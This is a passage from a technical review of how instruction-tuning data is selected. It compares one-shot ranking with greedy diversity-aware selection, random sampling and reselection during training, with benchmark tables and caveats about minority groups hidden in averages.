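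*Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024) defines an atypical example as one that is rare but could still arise naturally from the main data distribution, unlike an outlier, which comes from outside that distribution. The definition depends on where an example came from, and its position in the pool isn't enough to determine that. *Geometric Median Matching for Robust k-Subset Selection from Noisy Data* (2025) describes the resulting trade-off, in which methods that keep only typical examples avoid noise but overlook clean, informative examples that are less typical.

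Larger groups protect against some errors. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) points out that a model can infer the correct label for a mislabeled example if the data has many others from the same subpopulation. A lone example has no such support, and if its label is probably right, the model needs to memorize it. Selection can remove this protection by shrinking a group. If one of B's eight answers is wrong, the full pool has seven others to outweigh it. If selection keeps only one answer from B, there is a one-in-eight chance that it is the wrong one.

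Disagreement in preference data raises the same problem. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those cases were pure annotation error. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compared the words that annotators highlighted to justify their labels for hateful or offensive posts. The average overlap was 0.586 between annotators who chose different labels and 0.568 between those who chose the same one. If careless reading had caused the disagreements, the first figure would probably have been lower, although some annotators could still have misunderstood the labels.

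Information about the annotators can help to separate real differences of opinion from random answers. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) estimates a separate correct label for each group of annotators, along with how often each person answers at random. The test used simulated annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, with five labels per item. The estimates of annotator reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the truth, compared with 0.58 for an earlier model that assumes one correct label for everyone. The simulation followed the method's own assumption that reliable members of a group always agree, so real data would be harder. Accuracy was lower for the minority, mainly because some items had too few minority labels to tell a real difference of opinion from a random answer.

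## Experiments that replace one-shot with greedy selection

The invented pool in the previous section shows which examples each rule keeps, but only training runs can show how that choice affects a model. A clean experiment would change only whether each pick depends on earlier ones, and keep the pool, scores, vectors, budget and training recipe fixed. Four studies come close, but each also changes something else.

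| Study | One-shot rule | Replacement | Pool size | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bukharin and colleagues | Top-k by quality | Facility location plus quality | 15,000 to 1.3 million (five pools) | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* | Top-k by gradient influence | Graph cut plus synthetic examples | 270,000 | 1,350 to 13,500 |
| Nayak and colleagues | "Doubly greedy" top-k and three others | Round-robin | About 200,000 (two pools) | 500 to 10,000 |
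| *Data-DPO* | Top-k by one or two scores | The same scores plus distance to the nearest pick | 186,000 and 99,000 images with text | 5% to 15% |

Only Bukharin and colleagues report results for the prompts each model handles worst. None of the four studies measures which viewpoints remain in the training data or in the models' answers.

### Quality ranking with and without facility location

QDIT (2023) adds a facility location term to a quality score. Bukharin and colleagues tested it mainly on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 1, which is now several generations old. They compared it with top-k selection on the same quality scores, using the same budget in each pool and the same training settings, so the runs differed mainly in the facility location term.

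They measured the results in two ways. A reward model trained on human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness scored the answers to five sets of test prompts. Claude 2 also compared each answer with one from a model trained on all of Alpaca, and saw each pair in both orders. These comparisons give a winning score,

$$1 + \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{comparisons}},$$

so a score of 1 means that wins and losses balance. To measure the worst case, they averaged the rewards over the tenth of prompts where a model earned its lowest rewards. They also computed the winning score on the hardest tenth of prompts, again going by the reward model.

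Across the five pools, QDIT's average reward was 1.5% higher than that of quality ranking, and its reward on the worst tenth was 5.2% higher. Reward on the best tenth barely changed in most pools, though it fell by about 3% on Alpaca. Quality ranking had already raised the average reward by 11.6% over random selection, so most of the improvement in the average came from the scorer.

| Pool | Worst-tenth reward, quality ranking | Worst-tenth reward, QDIT | Hardest-tenth winning score, quality ranking | Hardest-tenth winning score, QDIT |
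|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrachat, 1.3 million | 3.405 | 3.497 | 1.175 | 1.280 |
| LMSYS-Chat, 1 million | 3.391 | 3.551 | 1.052 | 1.149 |
| Mixed, 270,000 | 2.973 | 3.054 | 0.989 | 0.973 |
| Alpaca, 52,000 | 2.306 | 2.513 | 0.873 | 0.924 |
| Dolly, 15,000 | 2.082 | 2.229 | 0.681 | 0.742 |

The Mixed pool, which combines Alpaca, Dolly and a third dataset, is an exception. The reward on the worst tenth still rose, but Claude 2's winning score on the hardest tenth fell from 0.989 to 0.973. The drop is small enough to be chance. Mixed was also the only pool where quality had a weight of 0.9 instead of 0.7, which left less weight for facility location.

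The percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score would shrink both percentages but leave all the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged. In raw units, the worst-tenth gain averaged 0.14, which means a judge would prefer the better answer about 53% of the time if those units follow the Bradley–Terry formula. On Ultrachat and Alpaca, the average reward rose by only 0.03, while the worst tenth gained 0.09 and 0.21. On the Mixed pool, the average gained more than the worst tenth, 0.14 against 0.08. The claim that diversity mainly helps the worst cases therefore clearly holds in only some pools.

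For every pool except Alpaca, the same reward model scored the training examples for selection and graded the trained models. This overlap probably doesn't explain QDIT's lead, because it should favor quality ranking, which selects by the reward model's scores alone. On Alpaca, where the quality scores came from ChatGPT, the worst-tenth gain was the largest, at 9%. Four different language-model judges also favored QDIT on the hardest Alpaca prompts.

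Comparing QDIT only with plain ranking doesn't show whether the gain comes from greedy selection in particular or from diversity in general. Bukharin and colleagues therefore also ran their threshold scan and their equal picks per cluster on Ultrachat. Both scored slightly lower than QDIT on average and often much lower on the worst cases. Among the four studies, this is the only direct evidence that greedy coverage improves results on the worst-handled prompts more than a simpler diversity rule does. It comes from one pool, and the researchers tried only one similarity limit and one number of clusters, but several values of QDIT's weight.

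Results were typically best when quality had a weight between 0.5 and 0.9, and dropped sharply at 0.1, where facility location almost entirely determined the selection. QDIT's advantage was largest at small data budgets. Beyond 50,000 examples, average reward improved only marginally and the worst-tenth reward sometimes fell, probably because a larger set has to include lower-scoring examples.

On standard benchmarks, QDIT had a higher average than quality ranking in four of the five pools, all except Dolly. On Ultrachat, the average over six benchmarks was 50.17 for quality ranking and 52.05 for QDIT. About 86% of that increase came from DROP, a reading test that requires steps such as counting and arithmetic. Quality ranking scored 17.01 on DROP, compared with 26.24 for a random draw and 26.73 for QDIT. On Alpaca, the DROP scores were 19.62 for quality ranking and 27.02 for QDIT. Quality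 ranking seems to have left out something the model needs for this test, which greedy selection restored.

Bukharin and colleagues suggest that QDIT helps because its training examples lie closer to the test prompts. One test prompt was a request for help making a short video. The quality-ranked set contained nothing similar, and the model trained on it just repeated the requirements. QDIT's set included a request for a short video on nutrition, and the model trained on that set gave usable suggestions. In every experiment, QDIT's set held the closest training example for more of the test prompts. The researchers add that the improvement is hard to attribute directly to these closer examples.

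The worst tenth is also made up of whichever prompts the reward model scores lowest, not prompts from a particular group of people, so it varies from model to model and some of its prompts may simply be difficult. If selection removed every example of a minority viewpoint and the model then gave fluent majority answers, neither measure would necessarily fall.

### Gradient ranking against graph cut

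*Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning*, from November 2026, uses the gradient influence scores of LESS but replaces top-k selection with a greedy graph cut. Its full method, QSGS, then adds a few synthetic examples. The pool contains about 270,000 examples from four instruction datasets. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had the following accuracy, averaged over three training runs, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects.

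| Budget | LESS | QSGS | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50.2 | 51.1 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 46.3 | 48.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.5% | 45.2 | 47.9 | 2.7 |

The widening gap is consistent with redundancy doing more harm in smaller sets. If a third of the selected examples repeat others, a set of 13,500 still has 9,000 distinct examples, but a set of 1,350 has only 900.

Greedy selection with graph cut accounts for just over half of the 2.7-point gap between QSGS and LESS at 0.5%. In a separate test, top-k selection with the QSGS gradient features scored 45.9, which is 0.7 points above LESS. Switching from top-k to graph cut raised the score by 1.5 points to 47.4, and adding synthetic examples raised it by another 0.5 to 47.9. The 0.7-point gain over LESS comes from changes to the scoring, or from chance. QSGS gives more weight to early checkpoints than LESS does, and it sums a candidate's influence on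 all the target examples instead of taking its highest influence on any one subtask.

The standard deviation between training runs was 0.5 points for LESS and 0.4 for QSGS. The 1.5 points from graph cut are well above that variation, but the half point from synthetic data is not. The breakdown covers only one model, one benchmark and one budget, so it doesn't show whether graph cut's share grows as the budget shrinks or how much of the 0.9-point gap at 5% comes from graph cut.

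The synthetic examples complicate the comparison because LESS had no access to them. The program creates them by taking the average gradient of the target examples and subtracting the part that the chosen examples' gradients can reproduce. The remainder represents what a model would not learn from the chosen examples. A model trained on a small part of the pool then writes new questions and answers based on the target examples, and the program keeps up to ten whose gradients best match the remainder. It does not check whether the new answers are correct. Adding ten worked best, and adding all the generated candidates lowered accuracy below that of graph cut alone.

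QSGS also beat LESS in every comparison at 0.5% on other models and benchmarks. Averaged over MMLU, a hard reasoning test called BBH and the multilingual TyDiQA, its lead was 2.2 points for Llama 2, 1.5 for Mistral 7B and 0.9 for Llama 3 8B. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* suggests that stronger models tolerate poorly chosen data better. The Llama 3 runs also used a larger pool of 17 datasets, which could also explain their smaller lead. All nine comparisons include the synthetic examples.

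LESS may also be a weak baseline at this budget. BM25, an old search formula that ranks texts by shared words, scored 46.6 on MMLU and 39.8 on BBH with Llama 2, compared with 45.2 and 38.3 for LESS. BM25 is also one-shot, and it came within 0.3 points of QSGS on BBH. Changing only the scoring method therefore improved BBH results almost as much as QSGS did by changing the scoring method, adding the penalty and adding synthetic data.

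Poor scores can also undo the benefit of greedy selection. QSGS computes its gradients after a warm-up run on a random 5% of the pool, ten times as much data as the final subset. When the warm-up used only 0.5%, the full method did worse than random selection. The penalty weight $\lambda$ mattered less. Accuracy varied by 1.1 points across a 50-fold range of $\lambda$, and the best setting was a small value that removed near-duplicates but otherwise selected examples by relevance.

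### Why facility location did worse than ranking

Replacing graph cut with other greedy objectives, while keeping the same gradients, gave much weaker results. k-center selection scored 1.6 points below graph cut, roughly level with top-k selection. Facility location, the objective that helped in QDIT, did worse than top-k. Greedy selection therefore isn't enough by itself to beat top-k.

The two studies used facility location to cover different sets of examples. QDIT sums over the whole pool, so a pick can improve the match for any of up to 1.3 million examples. The version tested against graph cut sums only over the small set of target examples. Suppose there are two target questions, and the pool has ten good matches for each, with similarities falling from 0.90 to 0.81. The first two picks are the 0.90 matches. Top-k selection would then take a candidate with a similarity of 0.89. Under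 facility location, that candidate improves neither target's best match, so its gain is zero, the same as for a candidate with a similarity of 0.05.

Because the gains ran out so early, roughly 1,340 of the 1,350 places went to examples that were nearly tied. A random draw scored 45.0 on MMLU and top-k scored 45.9, so a set of mostly arbitrary picks would probably score below top-k. Graph cut kept working because its relevance term doesn't shrink as the set grows. The second-best match for a target still has its full relevance, minus a penalty for overlap.

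This failure is weak evidence about how facility location performs over a full pool. But it matters for a developer who lists a few rare cases to protect and asks the program to cover them, because most of the budget could then go to arbitrary examples.

### The same gradients with different selection rules

Before Nayak and colleagues published their comparison at the ICML conference in 2026, the leading methods for targeted selection differed in their vectors, pools and budgets as well as their selection rules. Nayak and colleagues used LESS gradients as the vectors throughout and varied the selection rule. They chose subsets of 500 to 10,000 examples from a pool of about 198,000, trained Llama 2 7B on each subset with three random seeds, and tested it on five tasks covering reasoning, coding, mathematics, multilingual questions and professional knowledge.

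Round-robin selection tended to do best at small budgets, and the "doubly greedy" rule did poorly on three of the five tasks. At larger budgets, density-corrected neighbor selection and a new rule based on optimal transport did better. The new rule gives each target example a fixed amount of weight to distribute among the candidates, penalizes sending weight to dissimilar candidates, and finds the distribution with the lowest total penalty across all the targets. It then keeps the candidates that receive the most weight. Like the density-corrected rule, it is one-shot, because it computes every weight before choosing any candidates.

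This design isolates the selection rule better than the other three studies, but it tests only a weak form of greedy selection because round-robin doesn't penalize near-copies. Round-robin's advantage over the "doubly greedy" rule comes from giving every target a turn, so the result supports fixed shares for each target more than penalties for redundancy.

Round-robin may also lose its lead at larger budgets because it gives each target example an equal share of the picks. The mathematics task has eight target examples, so each gets 62 or 63 picks with a budget of 500 and 1,250 with a budget of 10,000. If the pool has only 100 good matches for one target, more than 1,000 of the picks for that target will be poor matches.

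Some of these patterns carried over to other models. Round-robin was also best on BBH for Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B, and optimal transport often did best on the professional knowledge test at high budgets for Olmo 3 7B. With Llama 3.2 3B, selecting data for all five tasks at once gave results close to those from selecting for each task separately.

Changing the pool had a much bigger effect. Nayak and colleagues repeated the experiments with 200,000 examples from Dolci Instruct, a newer collection with more mathematics, code, multilingual and safety data. They trained five models on its subsets, and no rule led consistently across tasks, budgets or models. Gradient vectors had done best on three of the five tasks with the first pool, but with Dolci Instruct, two kinds of vector that take less compute often matched or beat them on reasoning, coding and mathematics. A rule that does best on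 one pool may therefore not do best on another. The same caution applies to QSGS, whose Llama 2 and Mistral results all come from a single pool.

Another of their experiments suggests why the selection rule sometimes matters so little. They sorted the pool by gradient similarity to the targets and divided the closest tenth into ten bands. Training on 500 examples from each band gave similar test scores, even though the loss on the target examples rose steadily from the closest band to the farthest. If many different subsets near the target work about equally well, searching among them more effectively would improve results only a little.

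This experiment also shows that the value of a selection objective can be only loosely related to performance. In a coarser version that divided the whole pool into ten bands, the closest band by sentence embedding gave better test results than the closest band by gradient on four of the five tasks, despite a much higher loss on the target examples. At larger budgets, a random draw often matched the targeted methods.

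### How much the score needs correcting

*Data-DPO*, from August 2026, studies models that take both images and text. Its main ablation, a test that removes parts of a method one at a time, comes close to the clean experiment. It selects data with each of two scores alone and with both together, each time with and without a term for marginal diversity.

One score is a quality rating from 1 to 5. The other, which the paper calls the target model's preference, measures how easily the model learns from an example. The program takes a batch of 1,024 examples, updates a temporary copy of the model on them once, and records how far the loss on each example falls. A small network then learns to predict which of two examples will have the larger drop in loss, and scores the whole pool. Despite its name, the method doesn't select preference pairs or learn from human preferences.

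The diversity term is one minus a candidate's similarity to the nearest example already chosen, so it works like k-center selection. The similarity depends only on the image and the question, so two examples that share both but have opposing answers count as duplicates, as in QDIT. Each step picks the candidate with the highest sum of the terms in use.

The ablation used LLaVA-v1.5-7B and kept 10% of Vision-Flan's 186,000 examples. The figures below show average benchmark performance as a percentage of the same model's performance when trained on the full dataset.

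| Score | Without the diversity term | With the diversity term |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.30 (random draw) | 95.12 |
| Quality | 98.96 | 100.21 |
| Model preference | 92.33 | 99.26 |
| Model preference and quality | 93.25 | 102.63 |

Top-k selection by model preference did worse than random selection. Adding the quality score improved it by less than a point, which still left it below random. Adding diversity to preference alone raised the result by 6.9 points, and adding it to preference and quality together raised it by 9.4. *Data-DPO* explains that the preference score favors examples the model can learn quickly, so the selected examples cluster in a narrow, easy region.

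The diversity term helped the other selection methods much less, adding 1.3 points to quality ranking and nothing to a random draw. The gain from greedy selection therefore depends heavily on how much the score concentrates the selection in one region. The quality score may do this less because it has only five levels. Many examples tie at the top, so ranking by quality partly means choosing at random among them.

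This design separates diversity from the scores more clearly than the QSGS comparison does, because no cell adds new data and the budget stays the same. It doesn't compare greedy selection with a one-shot diversity rule, so selecting examples from clusters in one shot might have corrected the preference score just as well. The tables also don't report variation between training runs. Random selection scored 92.96 at a 5% budget, 95.30 at 10% and 93.82 at 15%. An extra 5% of the data is unlikely to have made the model worse, so differences of a point or two may be noise. Noise of that size could explain the 1.3-point gain for quality ranking, but not the gains of 6.9 and 9.4 points.

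The choice of model used to score the examples mattered almost as much as diversity. When the program measured how quickly a copy of the model already trained on a random 5% of the data learned from examples, the full method's result fell from 102.63 to 97.76. Methods like LESS and QSGS compute their gradients from this kind of partly trained copy.

A gain in the average over benchmarks can also come from a single benchmark. On the second dataset, LLaVA-CoT, the full method reached 102.73% of full-data performance with 5% of the data. The average exceeded 100% only because of We-Math, a mathematics benchmark on which the selected data gave a score of 47.64, compared with 31.90 for the full data. On the other eleven benchmarks, the method averaged 98.5% of full-data performance.

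The average can hide losses in the same way. VizWiz, one of the Vision-Flan benchmarks, consists of questions that blind people asked about photos they had taken. In the 10% ablation, a random draw scored 56.02 on it. Ranking by model preference scored 42.98, and ranking by preference and quality together scored 38.24, so adding quality made the loss worse even though it improved the overall average. Adding the diversity term raised the two rankings' scores to 55.20 and 56.38. But when the budget grew to 15%, the full method's VizWiz score fell to 50.19, about six points below a random draw, while its overall average rose from 102.63 to 102.70.

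## Whether either method beats random sampling

A random draw needs no scores, embeddings or gradients, so it takes almost no compute. It also preserves each group's share of the data on average, so a group that makes up 2% of the pool makes up an average of 2% of the subset, regardless of what its examples contain or how a judge would rate them.

Random sampling reliably includes examples from a small group only if the budget is large enough. Suppose a developer draws 10,000 examples from a million. A group of 1,000 contributes ten examples on average, and the chance that it contributes none is about 0.004%. A group of 100 contributes one on average and has a 37% chance of contributing none. Random sampling also preserves the pool's share of errors and duplicates, which is the main reason to expect a selection method could do better.

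### Two comparisons from 2024

In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested six methods that don't rely on a stronger outside model for scores. They selected from two pools of data. One was OpenHermes 2.5, with over a million examples from 16 sources, and the other was about 440,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. They used every method to choose 10,000 examples from each pool, trained two models on each selection, and compared the average benchmark scores with those from five random draws.

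| Pool and model | Range of five random draws | Best of six methods | All data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes, Qwen2 7B | 57.04–59.26 | 59.58 | 59.73 |
| OpenHermes, Llama 3 8B | 51.64–54.01 | 53.45 | 57.17 |
| WildChat, Qwen2 7B | 58.52–59.55 | 60.50 | 61.65 |
| WildChat, Llama 3 8B | 52.79–54.35 | 54.59 | 54.58 |

No method beat the best random draw by a full point. LESS did worse than all five draws in three of the four settings, though it had no target task here and used 1,000 random examples from the pool as its validation set.

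A Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two sets of scores, gave p-values of 0.30 or higher for every method, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. However, the test was unlikely to detect a modest gain because it ranks scores from different benchmarks together. A single model's scores ran from about 40 to over 80, so a gain of a point or two barely changes the ranks. Testing the averages instead would not have solved the problem, because with one run per method and five random draws, a method no better than random would score highest one time in six.

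Two of the six methods select for diversity. ZIP greedily adds examples that keep the chosen text hard to compress, and therefore low in repetition. It did best on WildChat for both models but scored within the range of random selection on OpenHermes, and it took about seven days to choose 50,000 examples. DiverseEvol uses k-center selection, but the full version would have needed over a terabyte of memory, so Xia, Yu and colleagues chose all of a round's examples at once. Two near-copies that were both far from the existing set could then both be chosen, so the experiment provides little evidence about true greedy k-center selection.

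One-shot clustering brought selection by cross-entropy up to the level of random sampling but not above it. Ranking OpenHermes by cross-entropy, which favors text the model predicts poorly, gave averages of 47.59 for Llama 3 and 54.02 for Qwen2, both below the range of the random draws. Taking the highest scores within each cluster raised these to 52.52 and 57.24, within that range. Selecting by text length within clusters beat every random draw for Llama 3, with averages of 56.23 on OpenHermes and 55.51 on WildChat, but not for Qwen2.

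*Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) tested smaller pools in more settings. It used four pools of 15,000 to 196,000 examples and budgets of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000, for over 60 configurations. It compared four methods with three random draws per setting, training the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges which of two answers is better, only DEITA's threshold scan beat random sampling consistently. It was also the only one of the four to check candidates against earlier picks. Its lead shrank by nearly 15% when the budget rose from 5,000 to 10,000.

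The methods ranked differently on other benchmarks. At the largest budget, AlpacaEval results had an almost negative correlation with results on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit requirements. Diddee and Ippolito also drew random samples from the examples that none of the methods had chosen. Models trained on these samples usually did worse than the other models, so the methods do find useful examples, but an ordinary random sample includes enough of them to be competitive.

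Selection could also cost more than it saved. Renting processors to run DEITA on Alpaca cost about \$34, while training on the entire dataset cost \$16.

### Selection from millions of examples

In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) selected up to 2.5 million examples from a pool of 5.8 million. Their best method, RDS+, represents each text by averaging the internal activations of the model they plan to train. It compares candidates with examples of the target tasks and chooses by round-robin. The table shows average scores over seven tasks for Llama 2 7B. In the first two columns, each task has its own subset and model, while the last column uses one model for all seven.

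| Method | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Random, equal shares per source | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |
| GTR sentence embeddings | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| NV-Embed sentence embeddings | 42.7 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| Instruction-following difficulty | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |

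With 326,000 examples, only RDS+ and one of the two embedding models beat random sampling with equal shares per source. Equal-share sampling scored 3.0 points higher than plain random sampling, nearly half of RDS+'s 6.4-point lead over the same baseline. The random sampling scores are averages over three runs and the others come from single runs, but gaps this large are hard to attribute to chance.

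A larger pool helped RDS+ and hurt the methods that rank by difficulty or loss. Choosing 10,000 examples means taking the top 5% of the smaller pool but the top 0.2% of the larger one. If odd or broken text scores highly under a method, the examples chosen from a larger pool probably include more of it.

RDS+ beat balanced random sampling at every budget tested. But when Ivison and colleagues counted the computation used for selection, RDS+ was worth using only at about 326,000 examples or more. Its advantage also depends on the target examples. When they replaced examples of the test tasks with prompts from WildChat, the average score at 326,000 examples fell from 50.9 to 47.8, almost level with balanced random sampling. These results support targeted selection, but they don't test redundancy penalties, because the round-robin procedure in RDS+ doesn't penalize similar picks.

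### Two studies in which diversity helped

NovelSum, the metric proposed in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, adds up how much each example differs from the rest of a dataset. With the default settings, example $x$ contributes

$$v(x) = \sum_j \frac{1}{r_j}\,\sqrt{\sigma_j}\; d(x, x_j),$$

where $d$ is cosine distance and $r_j$ is the rank of $x_j$ by closeness to $x$, with 1 for the nearest. Suppose an example has three neighbors at distances of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6, all with $\sigma_j = 1$. It contributes 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.5. Moving the nearest neighbor 0.2 farther away adds 0.2, while moving the farthest one by the same amount adds only 0.07.

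The factor $\sigma_j$ is the inverse of the total distance from $x_j$ to its ten nearest neighbors in the pool, so a given distance counts for more in crowded regions. This is meant to account for math or code examples that have similar embeddings but teach different things. In a small, isolated group, however, once one member has been picked, the other members' distances to it count for less.

The researchers built 53 datasets of 10,000 examples with different selection methods and trained Llama 3 8B on each. NovelSum had a correlation of 0.97 with performance on two chat benchmarks, compared with 0.77 for facility location. On Qwen2.5 7B, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.08. But the datasets included extreme cases, such as those with only 100 distinct examples or those drawn entirely from a weaker source. Among the five methods that chose from the full pool without adding duplicates, the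 correlation between average NovelSum and average performance is only about 0.8 for either model, and five points are too few to estimate it precisely.

NovelSelect greedily picks the example with the highest $v$ relative to those already chosen. The Llama 3 results below are averages over three runs, and none of the methods used quality scores.

| Method | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.18 | 75.47 |
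| Threshold scan | 6.17 | 72.57 |
| Facility location | 6.21 | 75.91 |
| k-center selection | 6.33 | 75.30 |
| Equal picks from k-means clusters | 6.33 | 75.46 |
| NovelSelect | 6.47 | 78.07 |

Only NovelSelect clearly beat random sampling on both benchmarks. Its lead may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers developed the metric with the same pool, model and benchmarks. One-shot clustering did as well as greedy k-center selection. The threshold scan did no better than random sampling here, although it consistently did better in Diddee and Ippolito's AlpacaEval tests. DEITA's quality and complexity scores may therefore explain much of its success in those tests.

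In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) chose worked solutions for supervised fine-tuning and measured the model only after training it further with reinforcement learning. Their program labels each step of a solution as, for example, a deduction, a check or a return to an earlier step. It turns the frequency and order of these labels into a vector, so solutions with similar reasoning count as similar.

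The selector combines one-shot and greedy selection. It clusters the solutions and gives each cluster places in proportion to its size, with at least one per cluster. Within each cluster, it runs k-center selection, starting from the example nearest the center. With 100,000 places and about 40,000 clusters, roughly two in five picks are therefore typical of their cluster. Plain k-center selection would pick more outliers.

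They chose 100,000 solutions from each of three public collections to train the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Their selector's average scores were 1.2% to 10.8% higher, in relative terms, than those of random sampling and every other baseline. The baselines included plain k-center selection on text embeddings, word counts and an approximation of gradients. On one collection, they also ran k-center selection on the reasoning vectors their selector uses, so the selector's lead there comes from its clusters rather than the choice of vector. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller gains are uncertain.

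A possible explanation is that this kind of reinforcement learning learns from differences between several attempts at the same problem, so it learns nothing from a problem when all the attempts fail or all succeed. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on diverse solutions had mixed results on 35 of 64 mathematics problems, compared with 30 for a model trained on deliberately similar solutions. This fits the explanation, but a difference of five problems is weak evidence.

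### Why the results differ

The larger the budget is relative to the pool, the less selection can matter. Any two subsets of 10,000 examples from Dolly's 15,000 share at least 5,000, which limits how much a selected set can differ from a random one. Two subsets of that size from a pool of millions may share almost no examples.

Nayak and colleagues proved an upper bound on how much targeted selection can lower the loss on a target task compared with a random sample of the same size. One part of the bound measures how far a random sample may differ from the whole pool, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Another measures how far the pool is from the target examples, and selecting more examples does not reduce it. The last part covers the distance between the target examples and the best subset. Random sampling is therefore more likely to match targeted selection when the pool already resembles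 the target. If the target is a rare kind of request in a pool of ordinary ones, the bound allows targeted selection to keep an advantage at any sample size.

The proof assumes a loss with a single minimum, which language models don't have. The rate of shrinking it guarantees can also be extremely slow. With vectors of 8,192 numbers, going from 500 to 10,000 examples reduces the main shrinking term by only 0.04%. If the data actually vary in ten dimensions, the reduction is 26%. In the paper's test on professional knowledge questions, the gap in loss between targeted and random selection did narrow as the budget grew.

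The pool's makeup may explain why random sampling did so well on OpenHermes but trailed RDS+ by several points on Ivison and colleagues' pool. OpenHermes already mixes 16 sources, so a random draw is varied. Two collections dominate the second pool, and a plain random draw repeats that imbalance. Xia, Yu and colleagues similarly note that earlier papers tested their methods on smaller pools from single sources.

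The number of random draws also affects whether a method appears to beat random sampling. In Xia, Yu and colleagues' OpenHermes experiments, the average scores from random draws varied by more than two points for each model. A method that scored 58.5 with Qwen2 would have beaten one of their draws by 1.5 points and lost to another by 0.8, so a 1.5-point gain over a single random draw could be luck.

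### What an average can hide

The same variation makes drops in performance for small groups very hard to detect in the average score. Suppose 1% of test prompts come from one group, and a model's score on them falls from 60 to zero. The average falls by 0.6 points, which is well within the spread between random draws.

A large loss on one benchmark may barely change the average. On WildChat, the batch version of k-center selection left Llama 3 with a coding score of 33.48, while the random draws gave 43.90 to 51.92. Its average was only 0.73 points below that of the worst random draw. Zhang and colleagues found large gains in mathematics from diverse rather than similar solutions, but on one collection the share of logic puzzles solved within four attempts fell from 6.00% to 1.75%.

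Targeted selection can do more damage when the target examples omit a group. Ivison and colleagues chose 939,000 examples to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts from the chat benchmark Arena Hard as targets. The model scored 84.5 on AlpacaEval, compared with 72.4 for balanced random sampling, but it scored 49.4 on the multilingual test TyDiQA, compared with 68.8 for balanced random sampling.

These losses show up in individual benchmark scores, but the loss of a minority view would not. WildChat includes political discussions, ambiguous requests and conversations that switch between languages, but Xia, Yu and colleagues tested the resulting models only on reasoning, mathematics, code, factual knowledge and instruction following.

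## Choosing once or choosing again during training

Most of the methods compared so far measure the pool once and then train on what they chose. But a model changes as it trains, so an example that was useful at the start may have little left to teach by the second epoch. Reselection responds to this with a loop:

1. Train the model on a first subset, often a random one.
2. Run the partly trained model over the pool to get new losses, gradients or embeddings.
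3. Use these to add examples to the subset or to choose a new one.
4. Train again, and repeat until the budget runs out.

Some methods run the loop at every training step. *OPUS* (2026) describes a version for pretraining in which the program receives a small buffer of candidates at each step and trains on a fixed share of them.

A method can choose data once or choose again during training, whether or not its picks depend on each other. *Diversify and Conquer* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) draws examples from clusters and changes each cluster's share after every round of training. Within a round, no draw depends on how similar the examples are. *Boosting LLM via Learning from Data Iteratively and Selectively* (Jia, Ren and colleagues, 2024) presents IterIT, which runs a greedy selection before each epoch.

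| | Selects once | Selects again during training |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot selection | LESS, top-k by gradient influence | Reweighted clusters, from Yu and colleagues |
| Greedy selection | QDIT, facility location plus quality | IterIT, difficulty times new vocabulary |

The greedy step can also run inside a single batch. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) gives the example of GREATS, which corrects for overlap between the examples in each batch.

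### Rounds at equal data sizes

*Self-Evolved Diverse Data Sampling for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) is an early test of reselection that compares applying the k-center rule once with applying it in rounds. Its method, DiverseEvol, first trains LLaMA 7B on 100 random examples. In each round, it embeds the whole pool with the latest trained model, adds the 100 examples farthest from those already chosen, and retrains from the original LLaMA. The one-time version also starts with 100 random examples but picks all the rest at once. The scores below are for the Dolly pool of 15,011 examples. GPT-4 graded the answers, and each score is a percentage of ChatGPT's total.

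| Test set | Examples | Once | In rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 300 | 67.38 | 69.09 |
| Vicuna | 700 | 73.90 | 79.69 |
| Vicuna | 1,100 | 73.21 | 77.90 |
| Koala | 700 | 58.10 | 58.78 |
| Koala | 1,100 | 57.56 | 62.29 |
| WizardLM | 300 | 50.94 | 57.42 |
| WizardLM | 700 | 61.82 | 62.94 |
| WizardLM | 1,100 | 60.97 | 62.15 |

Selecting in rounds scored higher than selecting once in every comparison, by 0.7 to 6.5 points. The smaller gaps may be noise, since the Vicuna score for selecting in rounds fell by 1.8 points when the data grew from 700 to 1,100 examples.

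The comparison may also mix up the two questions in the table above. The paper's algorithm, like the batch version that Xia, Yu and colleagues tested, measures distance only to examples chosen before the current round. If the code does the same, the one-time version picks all 1,000 examples without updating distances, while the version in rounds updates them after every 100 picks. The version in rounds could therefore be ahead partly because it avoids duplicates, which a proper greedy loop would do without retraining. A cleaner test would update distances after every pick in both versions, so that they differed only in their embeddings.

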